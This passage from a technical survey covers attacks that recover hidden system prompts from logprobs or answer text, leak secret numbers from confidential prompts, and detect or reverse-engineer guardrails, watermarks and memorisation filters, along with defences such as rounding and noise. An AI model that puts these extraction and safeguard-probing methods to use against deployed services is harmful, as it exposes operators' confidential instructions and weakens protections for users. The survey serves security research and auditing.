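These differences show that the prompt affects the distribution, but not that the prompt can be recovered from it. To test whether it can, Morris and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter. They collected about 2.3 million short instructions and recorded Llama 2 7B's distribution for the first token after each one, as a list of 32,000 logprobs. The inverter was based on T5-base, a small model with an encoder that reads a sequence and a decoder that writes one. They cut each list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, the size of the vector T5-base uses for each input token. The encoder read the pieces as if they were words, and the decoder wrote a reconstruction of the prompt.

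On held-out instructions from the same collection, the inverter recovered 27% of prompts exactly from the base model and 23% from the chat version. Morris and colleagues also tried 20 handwritten requests for the prompt. The best of these recovered 36.5% of prompts from the base model, but none recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

Inexact reconstructions need a softer measure. *Token F1* combines the share of reconstructed tokens that appear in the real prompt (precision) with the share of real tokens that appear in the reconstruction (recall):

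$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

One hidden prompt was a question about the rules of "a sit-and-go poker tournament", which the inverter reconstructed as "a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament". The original question has nine words, the reconstruction has eleven, and they share eight, so the F1 computed over words instead of tokens is 80%. This score is high even though the reconstruction is about the wrong kind of tournament.

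Specific details were the hardest to recover. When Morris and colleagues inserted personal information into prompts, the inverter recovered the country 76% to 87% of the time, but first names only 3% to 6% and last names 1% to 2%.

The inverter also needed almost the whole distribution. In a smaller version of the experiment, the 1,000 most likely tokens held 98% of the probability on average. Using only those tokens cut the BLEU score (overlap in words and phrases, on a scale of 0 to 100) from 38.5 to 21.4, and using only the top ten cut it to 4.6. The 20 logprobs that OpenAI's interface can return would therefore help little unless the outsider recovered the other probabilities through logit bias.

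### Using several steps of the answer

Some parts of a prompt barely affect the first token of the answer but do affect later ones. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* introduces PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), which gives the inverter the distributions from many steps. In one example, the word "afraid" in the hidden prompt became recoverable once the model had written "fear".

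With 32,000 logprobs per step, 32 steps would produce more than a million numbers. PILS compresses them by using the fact that a model's outputs lie in a subspace with only *d* dimensions. It subtracts the logprob of one reference token *r* from the others:

$$a_i = \log p_i - \log p_r = z_i - z_r$$

Each log-ratio *a*ᵢ is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the entries of *h*. In general, *d* of these ratios determine *h* up to multiplication by an unknown *d* × *d* matrix. The inverter can work without knowing the matrix because it is the same for every training example.

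The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the hidden prompt with greedy decoding, and record the logprobs of the same *d* + 100 or so tokens at each step of the answer. The extra 100 are there in case some tokens carry nearly the same information.
2. Convert each step's logprobs to log-ratios.
3. Pass each set of ratios through a small network that converts it to T5's input size.
4. Let T5's encoder read the sequence and its decoder write the prompt.

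The researchers trained PILS on the same collection of instructions that Morris and colleagues had used, which took about a week on four GPUs. They compared it with improved versions of the earlier logprob inverter and with output2prompt, a text-only inverter from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024). The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat:

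| Test prompts | Best earlier logprob method | output2prompt | PILS, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out instructions | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Code requests | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Questions to an assistant | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Unlike the held-out instructions, the code requests and assistant questions came from outside the collection used for training. PILS scored high on the code requests, so it can work on unfamiliar prompts, but it often failed on the assistant questions.

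Most of the improvement came from the additional steps. With one step, PILS recovered 24.3% of the held-out instructions, about the same as the best earlier method. On code requests, an inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4% of prompts when given 16 steps and 56.7% when given 32.

Chat models often rephrase a request at the start of their answer, which makes hidden prompts easier to recover. When a hidden prompt asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, Llama 2 Chat began by describing that script, so a person could have guessed the prompt from the text of the answer. Answers are much less likely to paraphrase the system prompt.

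PILS did worse on Llama 3 Instruct than on Llama 2 Chat. Using 32 steps on each model, it recovered 32.6% of the held-out instructions, 21.6% of the code requests and 5.1% of the assistant questions from Llama 3, compared with 45.4%, 56.7% and 9.9% from Llama 2. The researchers suggest that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes inversion harder. But they trained the Llama 3 inverter for only half as long, which could account for some of the difference.

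### The cost of attacking a closed model

For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, the earlier inverter would need all 100,277 logprobs from one step. PILS would need about 4,600 per step, a figure based on Finlayson and colleagues' uncertain estimate of the model's width. PILS could therefore use 21 steps and still need fewer logprobs in total.

If each API call reveals four logprobs, one step takes about 1,150 calls instead of 25,000. The best results in the table used 64 steps, which would take about 74,000 calls (294,000 logprobs) for each hidden prompt.

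An inverter is trained on outputs from the model it targets. For gpt-3.5-turbo, two million prompts with 16 steps each would require about 147 billion logprobs. Collecting that many is easy from an open model on one's own computer but unrealistic through an API.

An attacker could instead train the inverter on an open model and apply it to the closed one. The researchers tried this by using the tokens the two models share to translate one model's outputs into the other's format. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat had a token F1 of 84.2% on held-out instructions to that model, but only 37.7% on instructions to Mistral 7B Instruct. Output2prompt scored 61.0% on Mistral after the same kind of transfer. The researchers suspect that PILS learns features specific to the model it is trained on, while a text-based inverter has to learn more general ones.

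### Results on system prompts

System prompts turned out to be much harder to recover than user prompts. The PILS researchers tested two collections: "Awesome", a public list of ChatGPT prompts, and "Store", the system prompts of apps from OpenAI's GPT Store. They then fine-tuned the inverter on 50 prompts from each collection and tested it again on the others. These are the token F1 scores:

| Method | Target model | Awesome | Store |
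|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | GPT-3.5 | 28.8% | 37.6% |
| output2prompt | Llama 2 Chat | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| PILS | Llama 2 Chat | 38.3% | 34.1% |
| output2prompt, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 | 47.9% | 36.3% |
| PILS, fine-tuned | Llama 2 Chat | 50.7% | 43.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the same PILS inverter scored 88.9% on held-out user instructions. Its BLEU score fell even further, from 79.4 on those instructions to 7.7 on Awesome and 10.8 on Store. Fine-tuning raised the Store BLEU score to 16.4. At these levels, a reconstruction shares some words with the real prompt but few whole phrases.

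The comparison between PILS and output2prompt is less clear. Before fine-tuning, their scores on Store differed by less than the margin of error, and the Store test set had only 29 prompts. The fine-tuned versions targeted different models. PILS also had less information, since it saw only the answer to "Who are you?", while output2prompt used 64 sentences about the app's character and uses. More questions might help PILS, but the researchers did not test this.

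The researchers attribute the low scores to training that discourages chat models from revealing their system prompts. The inverter's training data probably also contributed. Its instructions were short, averaging 7 to 32 words depending on the source dataset, and few would have resembled an app's system prompt.

### Recovery from text alone

Most services return no logprobs, so text-only methods apply to many more services. Output2prompt sends ordinary questions, joins the answers and gives them to a trained T5 inverter. Its reconstructions often differ from the original wording but stay close in meaning, and *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* warns that this similarity could be enough to clone an app. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs no trained inverter and only five outputs, compared with output2prompt's 64.

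Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, use the target model itself to reconstruct the prompt. They reason that a model trained to turn prompts into answers has also learned much of what is needed to turn answers back into prompts. Giving the answers directly to the model worked badly, so they trained an encoder to convert the answers into vectors that the model can take as input in place of a prompt. The target model stays unchanged.

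The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different answers to the same prompt, which reduces the effect of random sampling. It then learns, from answers paired with their prompts, which vectors make the model write the correct prompt.

This method exactly recovered 10.4% of user prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt trained on the same data. It exactly recovered two of 500 system prompts (0.4%), while output2prompt recovered none. Token F1 on system prompts was 53%.

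Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the reconstructed system prompts in place of human judges, and the score was 94.2, which suggests the method usually recovers the general meaning. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the system prompts in both the training and test sets, so the inverter had trained on thousands of prompts in the same style as the ones it was tested on, and real operators' prompts would be less predictable.

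The method also requires a copy of the target model's weights. An attacker could use it against a chatbot built on an open model, but not directly against one built on GPT or Claude. Some information cannot be recovered from text. "3−1" and "1+1" both produce the answer "2", so someone who sees only the answer can't tell which question was asked.

### Measuring leakage in bits

An outsider may want only one fact from the hidden text, such as an access code. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much ordinary answers reveal about such a fact. The researchers put a random number in the system prompt of eight proprietary models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and told each model to keep it secret. All eight refused every direct request for the number.

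The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for 20 random two-digit numbers. They repeated this with 1,000 secrets they chose and trained a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the answers. An attacker could do the same with any model available through a public API, then use the decoder on someone else's chatbot with only the text of its answers.

For each digit of the secret, the decoder gives a probability to each value from 0 to 9. *Channel entropy* measures how uncertain the decoder remains about the true digits:

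$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log_2 q_{ij}$$

*N* is the number of digits, *M* is the number of test secrets, and *q*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct value of digit *j* in secret *i*. A perfect decoder scores zero, while one that learns nothing assigns each value a probability of 0.1 and scores 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit secret.

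If the decoder gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.5 and the correct second digit 0.1, the channel entropy is 1 + 3.32 = 4.32 bits, so the answers have revealed 2.32 of the secret's 6.64 bits. Apart from sampling error, 2.32 bits is a lower bound on the mutual information between the secret and the answers, because a better decoder might extract more.

These are the lowest channel entropies that Fairoze and colleagues found for two-digit secrets:

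| Model | Channel entropy | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 6.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 1.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 | 0.02 |

The decoder's best guess was right for every test secret with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The entropy for Opus is still 2.06 bits because it also depends on how confident the decoder is in its correct guesses.

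These are best cases, chosen from 18 types of request and several decoders, so they probably overstate what an attacker would get from a single attempt. With one standard type of decoder, averaged over three runs, the entropy for Opus was 4.2 bits, so the answers revealed about 2.4 bits.

Longer secrets were harder to recover. For four-digit numbers, the decoder recovered all four digits 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% by chance. The Opus result relied on follow-up requests for numbers that began with the digits already recovered. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was from Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the decoder recovered 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance.

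The models' attempts to keep the secret seem to cause the leak. A model that must not reveal 47 tends to leave 47 out when someone asks for random numbers. If the model otherwise chose two-digit numbers evenly, each other number would be missing from a list of 200 about 13% of the time, so an outsider could narrow 100 candidates to about 14 by looking for the missing numbers. Real models favour certain numbers, as Bruckner found, so the decoder has to learn each model's usual pattern first.

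Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance *suppression*, and the models that did more of it generally leaked more. Other numbers in the same prompt, which the models were not specifically told to protect, stayed at chance level.

Stronger confidentiality instructions could make the leak worse. The decoder identified 64% of digits from Claude Opus 4.6 under a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5%, which is below chance, under a one-line request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording. This evidence is limited because each test used only ten secrets and the researchers did not retrain the decoder for each wording.

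Collecting the training answers for two-digit secrets cost $134 for Opus, and the four-digit attack cost about $5,000. An attacker pays this once per model and can then use the decoder on many chatbots. However, the attacker must know how many digits the secret has. Requests for stories or other open-ended text also revealed almost nothing about the secret.

The researchers also tried to detect which personal memories were in Claude Opus 4.6's context from the emails and other routine text it wrote. A trained classifier detected 64% of the memories that were present, but also reported 32% of those that were absent. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8% of the present memories and reported 2% of the absent ones. When the researchers made the classifier strict enough to have the same 2% false positive rate, it detected 14%. All the memories came from one fictional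 user's profile, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other profiles.

### What this means for long system prompts

A production system prompt can run to thousands of words, far longer than most prompts in these experiments, and exact recovery becomes very unlikely at that length. If errors are independent, recovering 51% of 25-token prompts exactly implies a per-token accuracy of about 97.3%. At that rate, the chance of recovering a 1,000-token prompt exactly would be about two in a trillion.

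A single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, while a 1,000-token prompt contains at most about 15,000 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000, so the vector is large enough to encode the whole prompt. But a model learns to keep what helps it predict the next tokens, which may exclude much of a long prompt's wording. For example, a rule about refunds may have little effect on an answer about the weather, so an outsider would need to ask questions relevant to each rule.

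A reconstructed prompt that reveals a chatbot's role and general rules could be enough for an attacker to copy the product or plan a jailbreak, even if the wording is inexact. But inverters often get names, numbers and exceptions wrong. Someone with the same open model could check a reconstruction by running the model on it and comparing the logprobs with those from the service. An auditor could check in the same way whether an operator's published prompt is the one in use.

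Checking for one particular rule may be easier than reconstructing the whole prompt. As in the memory test, an outsider could write many system prompts with and without the rule, collect the model's answers and train a classifier to tell which answers came from prompts with the rule. None of these studies tried this on an operator's safeguards, and the memory classifier's false reports suggest that a rule classifier would need many answers to be reliable.

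Operators can limit the damage by keeping passwords, account numbers and other secrets out of the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* warns against relying on a model's training, or on the cost of an attack, to protect sensitive prompts. The experiments on secret numbers suggest that telling the model to keep a secret is not a dependable safeguard either.

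## What scores and output distributions reveal about safeguards

Some safety rules sit in the system prompt, where an inverter may recover part of them. Other safeguards act on the text itself. Content classifiers screen it, watermarks hide a pattern in it, and memorisation filters stop a model from repeating its training data. Each leaves a different trace in the outputs, and researchers have measured some much better than others.

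### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A content classifier gives a text *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the software flags the text if the score reaches a threshold *τ*:

$$\text{flag}(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a message scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.60, so the software flags it. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.65, the software no longer flags the message, but the score is still 0.62. If the vendor retrains the classifier instead, the score might rise to 0.71 and the message would still be flagged. Someone who sees only the flag would notice the first change but not the second.

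A refusal looks the same whether the score was 0.61 or 0.99, but the score shows which messages are borderline. That helps an operator decide what a person should review, and it gives an attacker the same information.

A caller who receives both scores and flags can work out the threshold, because it must lie above the highest unflagged score and no higher than the lowest flagged one. If 99 messages have scores spread at random between 0 and 1, the gap between those two scores will average about 0.02. A customer could rerun the same messages later to see whether the vendor has moved the threshold.

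OpenAI's and Microsoft's moderation services return graded results, but many commercial guardrails return only a decision, as Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard*. (A guardrail is a component that screens a model's inputs or outputs.)

All these results go to the developer who calls the service. A person using the developer's chatbot sees a score only if the developer passes it on. But someone who works out which moderation service the chatbot uses can open an account there and see the score directly.

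Even without scores, an outsider can partly predict where a guardrail goes wrong. Faulkner and colleagues ran 13 public datasets containing harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary text through three open-weight guardrails, then had other models predict whether each decision was correct. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate. It saw the text, the guardrail's decision and ten worked examples from datasets other than the one it was tested on.

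| Guardrail | Correct decisions | Harmful texts missed | Accuracy of the best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 83% |

The predictor was right 11 to 26 percentage points more often than simply trusting every guardrail decision. GPT-5.4 could have judged each text itself and compared its answer with the guardrail's, so the improvement does not mean that the decisions leaked much about the guardrails' internals. A small neural network that saw only the decision and a noisy fingerprint of the text gained at most 3 points.

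An operator can use such predictions to choose which of a guardrail's decisions to trust. With the best settings, Faulkner and colleagues could keep 37.5% to 52% of the decisions, with an error rate of 15% among those kept. The rest would need another check. An attacker could use the same predictions to look for inputs that the guardrail is likely to misjudge, though the study did not test this.

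### How a watermark shifts token probabilities

A text watermark is made with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can detect the mark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a common family called *red-green* watermarks. At each step, the software uses the key and the last few tokens, called the context, to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It then adds a fixed amount *δ* to the logits of the green tokens.

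In the three-token model from the first section, "yes", "no" and "maybe" have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If *δ* is 2 and only "no" is green, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. After a different context, "yes" might be green instead.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a tournament rather than a fixed boost. A hash function turns each combination of a key, a context and a candidate word *x* into a number *g*(*x*), either 0 or 1. The software draws candidates from the model's usual distribution and pairs them off. In each pair, a word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and ties are settled at random. Each further key adds another round.

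For a single round, this changes the probability of a word from *p*(*x*) to

$$p'(x) = p(x)\left[1 + g(x) - \sum_y p(y)\,g(y)\right]$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "overcast" or "grey", and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. The first round raises the probability of "overcast" to 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 75%. A second round with another key could raise it to 94% or lower it to 56%.

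After other contexts the key favours "grey", so the two words appear equally often over many contexts and a reader is unlikely to notice anything. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that an evaluation of SynthID-Text on about 20 million live Gemini responses found no statistically significant drop in user feedback. But after any one context, the same key always favours the same word.

Someone who has the keys can compute *g* for every word in a text. The average should be 1/2 in unmarked text and higher in marked text. *TextSeal* (2026) tests the difference with

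$$Z = \frac{S - N\mu_0}{\sigma_0\sqrt{N}}$$

where *S* is the total of *N* scores, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one score in unmarked text. If both are 1/2 and the scores in a marked text average 0.54, then 1,000 scores give *Z* = 2.5 and 4,000 give *Z* = 5.1. *TextSeal* prefers this formula to the trained detector that SynthID-Text's developers proposed, because an auditor can calculate its rate of false alarms. A false alarm could mean wrongly accusing someone of using AI.

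Claude's text watermark is weak where the model has little choice about the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. Only "Mathematica" is right after "Principia", so the watermark has no choice to influence. Code and lightly proofread text carry less of the watermark for the same reason.

### Detecting a watermark without the key

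An outsider without the watermark key can look for the bias that the watermark adds to a model's answers. Gloaguen and colleagues asked models to complete a sentence with one of four fruits. The sentence had a prefix, such as "I bought", followed by a context made of one digit repeated several times. A watermark's bias depends on the context and not on the prefix, so for a given digit it should shift the answers in the same direction whatever the prefix.

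Suppose these are the shares of answers that chose plums:

| Prefix | Digit 3 | Digit 5 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ate" | 50% | 85% | 52% |
| "I bought" | 40% | 80% | 38% |
| "I sold" | 61% | 90% | 60% |

The prefix makes some difference, but every row peaks at digit 5. If the digits had no effect, all three rows would peak in the same column by chance one time in nine. The real test used ten prefixes and nine digits, and with that many, all ten rows would peak in the same column by chance about three times in a billion.

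A real watermark produces a less clean pattern than this, so the test counts how many cells in each column are unusually high or low for their row. The test statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest counts. Random shuffling then gives a p-value, as in logprob tracking.

Gloaguen and colleagues designed separate tests for two other families of watermark. *Fixed-sampling* schemes replace the random numbers used in sampling with a secret sequence that starts at a random position for each answer. With *K* starting positions, one prompt can produce at most *K* different answers. The expected number of different answers in *n* attempts is

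$$R(n) = K\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

With 256 positions, 1,000 attempts at the opening of a story would give about 251 different texts. An unmarked model would normally give 1,000.

*Cache-augmented* schemes skip the watermark when a context has come up before. An outsider can ask a model to choose between two fruits, first with the context already in the cache and then after the cache is cleared. If the share of answers naming each fruit differs, the cache has exposed the unmarked distribution.

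On seven open models, the three tests detected the watermarks they were designed for in nearly every setting, and their median results gave no false alarms on unmarked models. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that a red-green test would cost less than $3 at GPT-4o's prices and that the others would cost less than 30 cents. No test found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135.

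The red-green test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, where the researchers had applied the watermark themselves. They did not detect it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's statement that only the Gemini website and app used the watermark. None of these commercial results showed whether the test could detect a watermark that a provider had installed.

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) introduced WaterBag, a scheme that a provider can use to make its watermark harder to find, though it also makes the watermark less able to survive changes to the text.

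### An audit of Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of the SynthID-Text watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, but it kept the key secret. The announcement allowed Desyatirikov to run the red-green test on a commercial model that Anthropic said was watermarked, Claude Fable 5.1. Desyatirikov tried ten versions of the test and found no sign of a watermark.

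One possible explanation is repeated-context masking, in which SynthID-Text leaves the next word unmarked if its context has already occurred. The public reference code checks only the model's own output for repeats. Desyatirikov altered the code on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, so that it also checked the prompt.

The red-green test spells out the digits in the prompt and has the model copy them, so the altered code always counted them as a repeat. The test's statistic, which ranges from 0 to 10, fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the unmarked model. But the watermark was still active elsewhere in the text. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software works this way, but the experiment shows that a negative result cannot rule out a watermark.

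Desyatirikov then tried to repair the test, but two attempts produced false alarms. One described the digits instead of spelling them out. It detected a "watermark" in an unmarked model because naming a digit changed which fruit the model preferred. The other worked on the open model but gave a positive result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was unmarked at the time. The wording of the request affected Claude's first choice of fruit, which in turn affected the choice that the test measured.

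The final version showed Claude a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without spaces, so that the context first appeared in Claude's own output. Nine numbers differed only in the last digit. Desyatirikov measured the difference between the highest and lowest column averages, which would be 0.35 in the plum example. The labels below follow Anthropic's own list of marked models:

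| Model | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.57 (marked) | not tested |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.12 (unmarked) | 0.47 (marked) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 (unmarked) | 0.13 (marked) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | 0.48 (marked) |
| Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 0.39 (marked) |

The official verdict on the September result for Fable was inconclusive. The result looks convincing, but it failed a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refusals in the first round ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. A filter that blocked some choices more than others could create the same pattern as a watermark, so one safeguard had interfered with the test for another.

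The size of the effect is not proof either. Qwen3-8B, an unmarked open model, scored 0.59 on the same test because its choice of fruit naturally depended on the last digit.

The change in Sonnet 5 is much better evidence. The effect appeared after Anthropic listed the model as marked, on identical prompts and with no refusals. The pattern across the nine digits also closely matched Fable's (correlation 0.86). A shared key would explain the match, whereas a natural preference for certain digits would already have appeared in September. This assumes that Anthropic changed nothing else about Sonnet 5 that would affect the test.

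The result for Haiku 4.5 remains unexplained. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that this model may not carry the watermark reliably if a user changes the temperature or similar settings, but Desyatirikov used the default settings.

Collecting more answers would not always help detect a watermark. In the local experiments, the test still mostly missed a SynthID-Text watermark with one key at 1,000 answers per cell, but it detected one with two keys at ten answers per cell. A single key can raise a 50% probability to at most 75%, and the test compares that shift with the natural variation between prefixes, which extra answers do not reduce.

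A provider could make an audit much easier by letting the auditor switch the watermark on and off. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes this for accredited auditors, who would use the two sets of outputs to judge whether a disputed text is marked, without needing the key. Anthropic instead offers a detector in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, and Desyatirikov has requested access.

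### What a memorisation filter gives away

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A memorisation filter blocks any output that matches the data, and one common design replaces the blocked token with the next most likely one. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a filter can reveal what the training data contain.

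If the filter works perfectly and a passage appears in the output, the passage is not in the filtered data. A missing passage is weaker evidence, because the model might not have written it anyway. Suppose the model would write the passage with probability *a* if nothing blocked it, and the outsider starts with a probability *π* that the passage is in the data. After the passage fails to appear, that probability becomes

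$$P(\text{in data} \mid \text{missing}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

If *a* is 0.95 and half of the outsider's guesses are right (*π* = 0.5), a blocked guess has a 95% chance of being right. If only 1% of guesses are right (*π* = 0.01), that chance is 17%, so a block proves little when most guesses are wrong. A filter that users can switch off gives clearer evidence, because the outsider can turn it off and check that the model writes the passage.

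GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had such a switch. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the filter on code that developers had added to tqdm, a popular public project, at different dates. It blocked some of the older code but none of the code added after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around then. The date matched the training cutoff of other OpenAI models from that period. The filter probably also blocked near matches, which would explain some false positives among the older code but would not affect the newer code that got through.

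A filter can expose data that the model never learned. In a simulation with open GPT-Neo models, Debenedetti and colleagues put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys in the filter's list but not in the models' training data. By checking which continuations the filter suppressed, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries per key. They did not test the attack on a real service, and a provider could make it much harder by limiting the number of queries.

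Some services compare requests across users and reject those that closely resemble earlier ones, to catch attackers who spread their work over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an outsider could use these rejections to learn what other people had asked.

### Presence, type and weakness

Detecting a safeguard does not identify its type or show how to get past it. The evidence for Claude's watermark mostly concerns whether it is present. The test responds to any watermark whose bias depends on recent tokens, so a positive result points to that broad family rather than to SynthID-Text, the method Anthropic had already named. Desyatirikov did not try to recover the key or to remove or forge the watermark.

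Anthropic says that rewriting every word removes the watermark, and anyone can do that without knowing whether a text is marked. A forger, however, has to imitate the watermark's pattern. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier work in which collections of marked text helped attackers both remove and forge several kinds of watermark.

Copilot was publicly known to have a filter that blocked copied code, though the filter's exact type remained unknown. Debenedetti and colleagues found the training data's cutoff date without knowing the filter's type or stopping it from working.

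In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified which of four open-source guardrails protected chatbots they had built, with perfect accuracy in several scenarios. This kind of identification requires the right guardrail to be among the candidates tested, and a company's private guardrail would not be.

### Should safeguards be secret?

Operators have good reasons to hide the details of a safeguard. Someone who knows which open-source guardrail a service runs can download it and study it for as long as they like. Otherwise, they have to experiment on the live service, where the operator can count their queries and close their account. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could help people choose unwatermarked models or plan attacks on a watermark.

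The opposing view is that a safeguard should work even if attackers know its design. Cryptographers have long followed this rule, which allows only the key to be secret. Debenedetti and colleagues assume in most of their attacks that the attacker knows which filters a system uses. They argue that this information probably does not stay secret and that developers tend to choose from a few standard tools. The Copilot test supports their argument, because it worked without details of the filter.

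Copying a guardrail may also be cheap. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they imitated the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for under $85, with a rule-matching score above 0.92. However, they saw only final replies, which also reflect the models' own refusals.

Secrecy also makes it harder for honest outsiders to check for a watermark. Desyatirikov sent thousands of queries to a model that Anthropic had publicly listed as watermarked. The refusals made the official verdict inconclusive, but without the detector Desyatirikov also could not check whether any of the answers were watermarked. A regulator without access to the detector would have the same problem.

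Hiding which guardrail a deployment uses also doesn't make a weak guardrail more effective. The three guardrails that Faulkner and colleagues tested missed about half of the harmful texts in general public datasets, so many harmful requests would get through even if the people sending them didn't know which guardrail was running.

None of these studies tested attacks on the same safeguard both with its details hidden and with them published, so nobody has measured how much protection secrecy adds. The amount probably depends on what the secret is. A provider that loses a watermark key can switch to a new one and keep the old one to check earlier texts. It can also move a classifier's threshold, although that changes which messages the classifier blocks. But if a memorisation filter reveals a private document, the provider cannot make it secret again.

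## Rounding, truncating and adding noise to the signals

A provider can make the signals that expose a component less informative, instead of removing them or keeping the component secret. The API still returns scores or logprobs, but rounds them, adds noise to them or returns fewer of them. Researchers first tried these defences on ordinary classifiers.

### Confidence masking in classifiers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that confidence scores can give away a whole model. A logistic regression classifier multiplies each of an input's *d* features by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the conversion:

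$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the weights and the constant. With a similar method, 650 queries to Amazon's service, costing $0.07, produced a copy of a digit-recognition model that agreed with the original on every test input.

Rounding makes these equations slightly wrong. If the true sum is 1, then *p* is 0.7311. Rounding that to 0.73 and reversing the conversion gives a sum of 0.995 instead of 1. The error is larger when *p* is near 0 or 1. For example, a rounded value of 0.99 could stand for any sum from 4.18 to 5.29.

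In experiments, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only the predicted labels. The attack on decision trees uses the confidence score to recognise which branch an input has reached, and rounding makes different branches look alike. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on some trees, but on two others it kept working well until the scores had only two decimals. *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding to two decimals barely affected the theft of neural networks, and that rounding to one decimal weakened its attack without stopping it.

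Scores can also reveal whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Classifiers tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, and *membership inference* attacks exploit this. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposes adding noise to the scores as a defence. The defender trains its own membership detector, then searches for the smallest change to the scores that makes the detector rate membership and non-membership as equally likely, without changing the top label. The defender then applies this change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit.

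Without MemGuard, attacks on a dataset of people's locations were right 65% to 81% of the time. MemGuard reduced them all to chance when the absolute changes to the scores added up to about 0.8 on average. This large distortion moves 0.4 of the total probability, enough to lower a top score from 0.9 to 0.5.

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got around MemGuard by ignoring the scores. They added random noise to a record many times and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. Labels that stayed the same more often usually had higher scores, so the count can replace the hidden score. The table gives the accuracy of each attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The baseline attack classifies every misclassified record as absent from the training data.

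| Dataset | Baseline | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Labels only, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
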